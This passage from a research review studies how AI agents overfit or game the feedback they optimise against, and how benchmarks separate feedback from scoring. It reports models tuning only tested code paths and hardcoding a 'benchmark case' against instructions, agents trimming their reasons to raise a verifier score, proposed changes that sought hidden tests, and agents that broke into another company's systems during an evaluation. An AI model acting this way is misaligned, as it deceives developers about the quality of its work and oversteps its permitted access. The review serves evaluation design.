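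To check this explanation, they chose the final model using the same hidden examples that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted those examples, the chosen model should have been much worse than one chosen with the untouched set, but the difference was small. The experiment hid the labels and fixed the score at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Still, the most likely reason for the improvement is that the agents received a better score, since they received a score after every submission in both versions.

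### Letting an agent consult its checker first

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, gave agents extra access to a check instead of restricting it. Their agents designed small prediction systems and gave reasons for each design, for example that the system relied on a particular column of the data. A program called the verifier tested each reason. For a claim that a column mattered, it removed the column, retrained the system and measured how far accuracy fell. The overall score was roughly the average fall across the agent's reasons.

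Two groups of agents worked on six tasks, with three runs per task in each group. Both groups could list the available columns, but only one could also query the effect of removing a column, up to four times per round, before committing to a design and a set of reasons. The agents used nearly all of these queries. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without queries, then with them. The last column repeats the verifier's measurement on data not used in the search.

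| Task | Reasons per round | Share of tested reasons that passed | Score on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 12.4 → 11.7 | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 10.5 → 10.3 | 38% → 41% | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Artificial data with 500 columns | 25.6 → 14.8 | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Butterfly photographs | 15.5 → 14.3 | 49% → 50% | 0.093 → 0.090 |
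| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 46% → 49% | 0.040 → 0.041 |

On four tasks, agents with queries gave fewer reasons, and a larger share of them passed. Lee and colleagues had said in advance that this pattern would be a sign that agents were dropping failed reasons rather than finding better ones. On three tasks, the held-out score fell by half or more. On the credit task, a developer who looked only at the share of reasons that passed would have seen an improvement.

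Most of these changes could be noise. When Lee and colleagues ran one setup twice, the number of reasons differed by up to 11.4% and their pass rate by up to six percentage points. Of the changes in the four-task pattern, only the drop in reasons on the artificial data and the rise in the pass rate on the credit task were larger than that.

The credit task also had the only clear fall in the held-out score, but a scoring rule may explain part of it. The rule capped the measured effect of removing columns from systems with ten columns or fewer, and it applied to all three final designs from agents with queries and none from the other group. The evidence that query access made the agents' reasons less reliable is therefore suggestive at best. The systems predicted about as accurately in both groups, so any overfitting affected the explanations rather than the predictions.

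Because Lee and colleagues' verifier averages over reasons, an agent can often raise its score by giving only its safest ones. Yet agents didn't shorten their lists of reasons, even when the verifier's score counted far more than accuracy in the search. When the researchers explained the averaging rule and asked for fewer reasons, agents cut their lists by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. The agents had little chance to discover the loophole themselves, because the ordinary feedback never mentioned the number of reasons and no run had more than 38 proposals. Leaving a detail out of the feedback may delay this kind of gaming, but it offers little protection once the agent knows the scoring rule.

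### What a coarser reply can and can't fix

The results from code repair and machine-learning research differ partly because the checks had different weaknesses. Bertran and colleagues scored models on thousands of examples drawn at random from the same source as the holdout. The main risk with such a sample is that a model scores well by luck, and coarser feedback gives the agent less information about which chance details of the sample to exploit.

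A test that a model writes from a bug report covers the cases the model came up with, not a random sample of cases. If the same model also writes the patch, it may miss the same cases there. Restricting feedback from the test doesn't add the missing cases, because that requires a broader or more independent test.

How much a coarse reply limits an agent also depends on whether the agent can find its own mistakes. In *Seq@K* (2026), a study of repeated attempts, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that each attempt had failed made its success rate within five attempts 17 to 26 points higher than with five independent attempts on two programming benchmarks. For two weaker models, the same feedback changed the result by at most 3.3 points. On another benchmark, which graded answers against a list of requirements, it added only about one point on average across six models. Written criticism helped much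 more on that benchmark, but only when the critic had seen the list.

A developer can also get detailed feedback from a source other than the hidden tests. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find faults in programs by writing and running its own tests, without seeing the official tests or a correct solution. They used its diagnoses to guide another model, GPT-OSS-120B, through the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385.46 points with these diagnoses, enough for a gold medal, and 334.6 with replies from the contest's judging system, which was not enough. It could make up to 50 official submissions per problem in both cases.

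The diagnoses contained more detail than the official replies but revealed nothing directly about the hidden tests. The diagnoses can be wrong, because the diagnosing model must infer what a correct program should do. For the bicycle table, a similar helper could check the trip records for duplicated lines without access to any of the published counts.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared marks for each component with pass/fail replies on the same tasks while holding out a separate set of tests. Ahmed and colleagues used a holdout, but compared pass/fail replies with the full text of a test. Bertran and colleagues also used one, but compared one-bit replies with a single overall score. Ray and Goyal varied the parts of a reply in their text game, but measured only whether a plan won that same game.

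The closest experiment is in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026). Seven models wrote control software for five simulated devices, such as a tank with a pump, and tried each task three times with each kind of feedback. They succeeded in 48 of 105 runs when hidden tests returned only pass or fail, and in 56 of 105 when the replies also described the failures.

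All of that gain came from the five smaller Qwen models, which went from 21 to 31 successes out of 75. The two GPT models went from 27 to 25 out of 30, so the extra detail made no clear difference to them. The same hidden tests produced the replies and decided whether the final program passed, so some of the ten extra successes could be programs that fit those tests but would fail others.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has the same limitation. Its agents build whole software projects from written descriptions. Showing them the complete test suite raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4%, but those same tests produced the final score. *SpecBench* (2026) shows that scores on visible tests can be misleading. On long programming tasks, all its models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on tests they hadn't seen.

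The missing experiment would be simple to set up. A researcher could split each task's tests at random into two halves and use one half for feedback. The same agent would attempt every task in two separate runs, one with component marks and one with pass/fail replies, under the same limit on submissions. The other half of the tests would show which runs produced better programs. Comparing only the programs that passed the feedback tests would be misleading, because one kind of reply might help the agent pass those tests on more of the hard tasks. The researcher should also report the number of tasks, out of all those attempted, on which the agent's program passed both halves.

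An experiment on whether restricting feedback reduces overfitting would need to be much larger than the code-repair study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overfitting from 25% to 15%, it would need about 250 programs that passed the feedback tests under each kind of feedback. When the generated test supplied the feedback, Ahmed and colleagues had at most 22 repaired patches per model in each setting.

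The researcher would also have to allow for differences between the two sets of tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, warns that a hidden score can be lower because of harder cases, different scoring or random variation. Where possible, it also measures the drop for a fixed reference design that the agents didn't produce. On a task about a multistorey concrete building, the agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs, and only that extra drop is evidence of overfitting.

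## What agents fit when they search against a visible score

A low score on hidden tests shows that an agent's program works badly outside the feedback tests, but someone has to read the program to find out why. In August 2026, Gallego read programs for graphics processors that three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) had written while trying to raise a visible score. In each of the 22 tasks, which came from scientific computing and cryptography, the model started with a working program and had to make it faster.

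The score came from running the program on three configurations, such as three grid sizes. In each of a run's 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a new version, and the system kept it only if it scored higher than the best so far. After each round, the system told the model whether the output was correct on each configuration and how fast the program ran, as a share of the chip's estimated maximum. Gallego's sample reply lists three correct results at 21.4%, 25.8% and 26.8% of the maximum, with an overall score of 24.6%, their geometric mean. An error on any configuration reduced the overall score to zero.

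This is component-level feedback, like a list of correct cells, except that each mark also comes with a speed. A fourth configuration never appeared in the replies, and Gallego measured it only after the last round. It differed from the others in size, another parameter or the kind of data.

The models completed 65 runs, and in 53 of them the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. In 37 of those 53 runs, the program was also correct and at least 5% faster on the hidden configuration.

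| What the final program did | Wins | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned only the tested branch | 9 | No |
| Had wrong code in an untested branch | 2 | No |
| Used a strategy suited only to the tested data | 3 | No |
| Improved, but had no room to run faster on the hidden configuration | 2 | No |
| Had a branch for a hidden configuration that the task text disclosed | 4 | Yes |
| None of these | 33 | Yes |

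In 12 of the 16 failures, the gain disappeared, and the program ran the hidden configuration at 88% to 102% of the original speed. Two other programs produced wrong output, and the remaining two ran at 34% and 23% of the original speed.

### What the models fitted

The most common problem was that agents wrote a fast branch for the tested configurations and neglected the branch for everything else. One task multiplies several tables entry by entry and adds up the results. Every tested configuration had two tables, while the hidden one had three and used a different kind of arithmetic. Opus wrote a special branch for two tables, which it called "the benchmark case". The program became 8.14 times as fast on the tested configurations but ran at 90% of its original speed on the hidden one.

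The instructions for that task prohibited building such values into the program and required it to read the number of tables each time it ran. Opus's program read the number but then checked whether it was two, so it still had that value built in.

A program can have the same problem without any such check. In another task, Opus sped up a shared multiplication routine by giving it a small table of stored values. The tested configurations needed three copies of the routine at a time, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast. The hidden configuration needed 15 copies, which overflowed the chip's fastest memory, and the program ran at 34% of its original speed. The hidden configuration does not appear in Opus's recorded reasoning for any of the ten rounds.

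Engineers often write a fast branch for the most common case, and all nine of these programs still gave correct output on the hidden configuration. But the tuning matters because the tasks asked for programs that handle any parameters, so speed on three configurations was supposed to indicate speed on others.

An untested branch can also be wrong. The system tested a random-sampling task in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Opus wrote separate code for each and used the 32-dimension code for any other number, and its output was wrong on the hidden configuration, which had 24 dimensions. In a cryptography task, Gemini wrote a branch for a second kind of arithmetic, but one constant of about nine billion was off by five. None of the tested configurations used that branch, so no reply could have revealed the mistake. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its program was 27.2 times as fast as the original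 on the hidden configuration.

Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the hidden configuration. One, for a program that computes hashes (short codes that identify a piece of data), named the hidden variant, SHAKE128, and gave its settings. Gemini's program contained a branch labelled "SHAKE128 Fast Path" and ran 15.7 times as fast on that variant. Gallego counts four programs of this kind among the 37 that carried over, because they were fast on the hidden configuration. But their hidden scores don't measure how well the programs handle cases the model didn't expect.

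Listing the possible cases isn't harmful in itself. In another hashing task, Opus wrote separate code for each of the three sizes the description allowed and tuned all three equally. Its program ran 6% faster than the original on the hidden size.

In the remaining problem cases, the programs relied on a feature of the tested data. For example, one task sorts points into numbered buckets and adds up each bucket. The tested data spread the points evenly, so Gemini's program assigned one worker to each bucket. In the hidden data, one bucket got about 38% of the points, and its worker had to process them one after another. The speed-up fell from 6.87x to 1.02x.

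Opus's program for simulating a magnetic material had a similar weakness. It was about 4% slower than the original on the two larger grids tested, but the system kept it because a gain on the smallest grid raised the average. The replies listed the speed for each grid, but the rule for keeping a program used only the overall score.

The improvements were real in the two harmless cases. Opus made a wave simulation 26% faster on the tested grids, mainly by speeding up the smallest one. On the hidden grid, the original and new programs both ran at 97% of the chip's maximum, so no program could have been 5% faster.

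Many of the gains that carried over to hidden tests did so even when those tests differed greatly from the visible ones. Opus sped up a program for calculations on elliptic curves, which are used in cryptography, by a factor of 2.70 on the tested curve and 2.71 on a different, hidden one. The program read the curve's parameters when it ran and used the same code for both curves.

### Whether the feedback was to blame

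The system kept whichever version of a program scored higher, and nobody asked the models to exploit the tests. Programs fitted to the tests still came from all three models and appeared in both fields. The audit is therefore good evidence that this behaviour can arise in ordinary optimisation, and it shows what forms the behaviour takes.

It is weaker evidence of how often this happens. If the 53 wins were independent, 16 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 20% to 44%. But several wins come from the same tasks, and each result depends on one hidden configuration. If the hidden configuration in the table-multiplying task had also used two tables, Opus's program might well have passed.

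The categories also depend partly on judgement. Claude Fable 5 assigned them, citing specific code or measurements each time, and a second model graded 21 of the programs without seeing the first grades. The two models chose the same category for 15 programs, and for 18 they agreed on whether the program had fitted the tests or was harmless. The 21 included all 16 failures but only five of the wins that carried over, so some of the other wins may have milder versions of the same problems. In the bucket task, for example, Opus's speed-up fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times, which was still enough to pass.

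Gallego also repeated three of Opus's runs. The new table-multiplying program again ran at 89% of the original speed on the hidden configuration, but the shortcut was different. This time, Opus had sped up only the kind of arithmetic that the tested configurations used. In the task with the shared multiplication routine, Opus found no faster program on the second run. The third repeat again produced a sound program.

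Other audits have found agents trying to get at the tests or the scoring. In one search described in *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed six changes to a coding agent's software, and a safeguard rejected them all because each tried to restore access to hidden tests. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated agents that broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

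None of these audits compared different levels of feedback, so none can show that a particular level caused the behaviour. Every run in Gallego's audit received the same detailed replies. With one-bit replies, the models would still have known the scoring formula from their instructions, and the system would still have kept whatever raised the score. Gallego proves that fitting would remain possible with one-bit replies, but the proof doesn't show how often models would do it.

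### Removing the disclosed configurations

Gallego ran a controlled test of the disclosures in the task descriptions. The three models attempted the three affected tasks again, once with the hidden configuration disclosed and once without it. The replies and the scoring stayed the same. The table gives each program's speed on the hidden configuration as a multiple of the original speed, and "branch" marks a program with special code for that configuration.

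| Task | Model | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Opus | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Hashing | Gemini | 14.30 (branch) | 11.01 |
| Hashing | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 (branch) | 10.53 |
| Lattice cryptography | Opus | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Lattice cryptography | Gemini | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Lattice cryptography | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 (branch) | 0.68 |
| Hash chains | Opus | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| Hash chains | Gemini | 16.33 (branch) | 20.32 |
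| Hash chains | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79 (branch) |

With the disclosure, four of the nine programs had a branch for the hidden configuration. When Gallego removed the disclosure, all four branches disappeared, but GPT-5.5 wrote a new one in the hash-chain task. The hidden configuration there used 32-byte values, a standard size that the model could anticipate from general knowledge. The model also tuned the code for the other sizes.

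The overall pass rate hardly changed, going from eight of nine without the disclosure to seven of nine with it. In the two hashing tasks, the hidden configuration used the same underlying calculation as the tested ones, so a program didn't need a special branch to run fast on it.

The lattice task is different because its hidden configuration changes the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program ran 2.31 times as fast as the original when the change was disclosed to the model, but only 0.68 times as fast when it wasn't. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had masked a failure to generalise. That is plausible, but Opus and Gemini failed the same task with the disclosure and passed without it. With only one run in each setting, any of these three differences could be due to chance.

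### Choosing what to hide

From the audit and this test, Gallego concludes that a hidden component is a useful safeguard only if the task text doesn't disclose it and the agent can't easily list the possibilities. The lattice task fails the second condition even without a disclosure, because its hidden parameter comes from a short public list of standard values, including 3,329, 12,289 and 8,380,417, and a program can have a branch for each.

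An input size drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities is much harder to anticipate, especially if the draw avoids round numbers. In two tasks, GPT-5.5 had written fast code for grid sizes that are powers of two, such as 256. The hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed this, but a hidden size of 512 might not have, because it is also a power of two.

Testing at unpredictable sizes doesn't expose a program like Gemini's bucket sorter, which didn't rely on a guessed configuration and failed because the data had a different pattern. A good hidden component may therefore need unfamiliar data as well as an unfamiliar size. It should also measure whatever the visible score measures, because a hidden check of correctness alone would have passed all nine programs in which only the tested branch had been tuned.

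Gallego also recommends searching the code for branches that test parameter values. This takes little effort and finds explicit branches, but it would have missed both the overloaded multiplication routine and Gemini's wrong constant. Those faults appeared only when the programs ran on something new.

For a program that counts bicycle trips, the months are a poor choice of hidden component because there are only twelve, and an agent could write special code for each. The scheme could instead copy the trip records, add a random number of made-up trips at each station and run the program on the copy. Each count should then rise by a known amount, and the agent would have no list of likely answers to prepare for.

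### How benchmarks for research agents separate feedback from scoring

Benchmarks for agents that build machine-learning models have the same design problem. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent can check as often as it likes whether its file of predictions is valid, but the checker never returns a score, so the agent has to compare its models on labelled examples that it sets aside from the training data.

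A hidden test set then determines whether the agent's final entry would have won a medal. Chan and colleagues took the medal thresholds from Kaggle's private leaderboards because entries sometimes overfit the public ones.

This design prevents the agent from fitting the test set through the checker's replies, but the agent still has to choose its best model using an imperfect score. In the original experiments, the best system won a medal in 16.9% of competitions when it had one attempt. When it had eight, at least one attempt won a medal in 34.1% of competitions, but a user with eight models and no hidden labels wouldn't know which one to submit.

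Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Overfitting may not explain all of this difference, since the entry with the best test score is also likely to have been lucky on the test data.

In their own system, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reserved a tenth of the labelled examples for scoring models during the search and another tenth for picking the final entry. With this split, picking the entry by test score instead would have improved the average ranking by only about four percentile points after 24 hours, and slightly less after 72. They warn that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

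| Study | Reply during the search | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Whether the file is valid | Hidden test set |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | One score on hidden examples | Hidden test set, after a second hidden set has picked the model |
| Bertran and colleagues | One score, or one bit | Separate holdout |
| Gallego | Correctness and speed for each tested configuration | One hidden configuration |

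A gap between validation and test results can be hard to interpret without its sign. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents, subtracts an agent's improvement on the test data from its improvement on the validation data. A positive result suggests that the agent overfitted the feedback, while a negative result suggests that the test data was harder. But the paper's main gap measure drops the sign, so a large value could mean either.

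The size of the gap can also depend on whether the agent can open the validation data, as in the stress test by Bertran and colleagues.

Even with no scores to fit, an agent may find a solution elsewhere. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to look up solutions online and check how agents produced their work. They provide a tool that searches an agent's logs for broken rules, compare its code with the 50 top public solutions for the competition, and disqualify any attempt more than 60% similar to one of them.

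Leaks have become a bigger concern as results have improved. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. The leaderboard has since paused new submissions to keep results fair and comparable. Some systems search the web while they work and can find winning solutions to the competition they are attempting. Others use collections of advice drawn from past competitions.

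Excluding the target competition by name doesn't always keep its winning code from an agent. For example, one top solution to the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest on Kaggle reuses code from the winner of the first, so an agent attempting the first contest could find that code in material about the second.

To rule out such routes, Jin and colleagues chose 12 target competitions and collected advice only from 148 others that the targets could not have influenced. The advice still raised an agent's normalised test score by 123.9% compared with no advice. Past solutions can therefore help an agent a lot even when they don't contain the answer to its current task.
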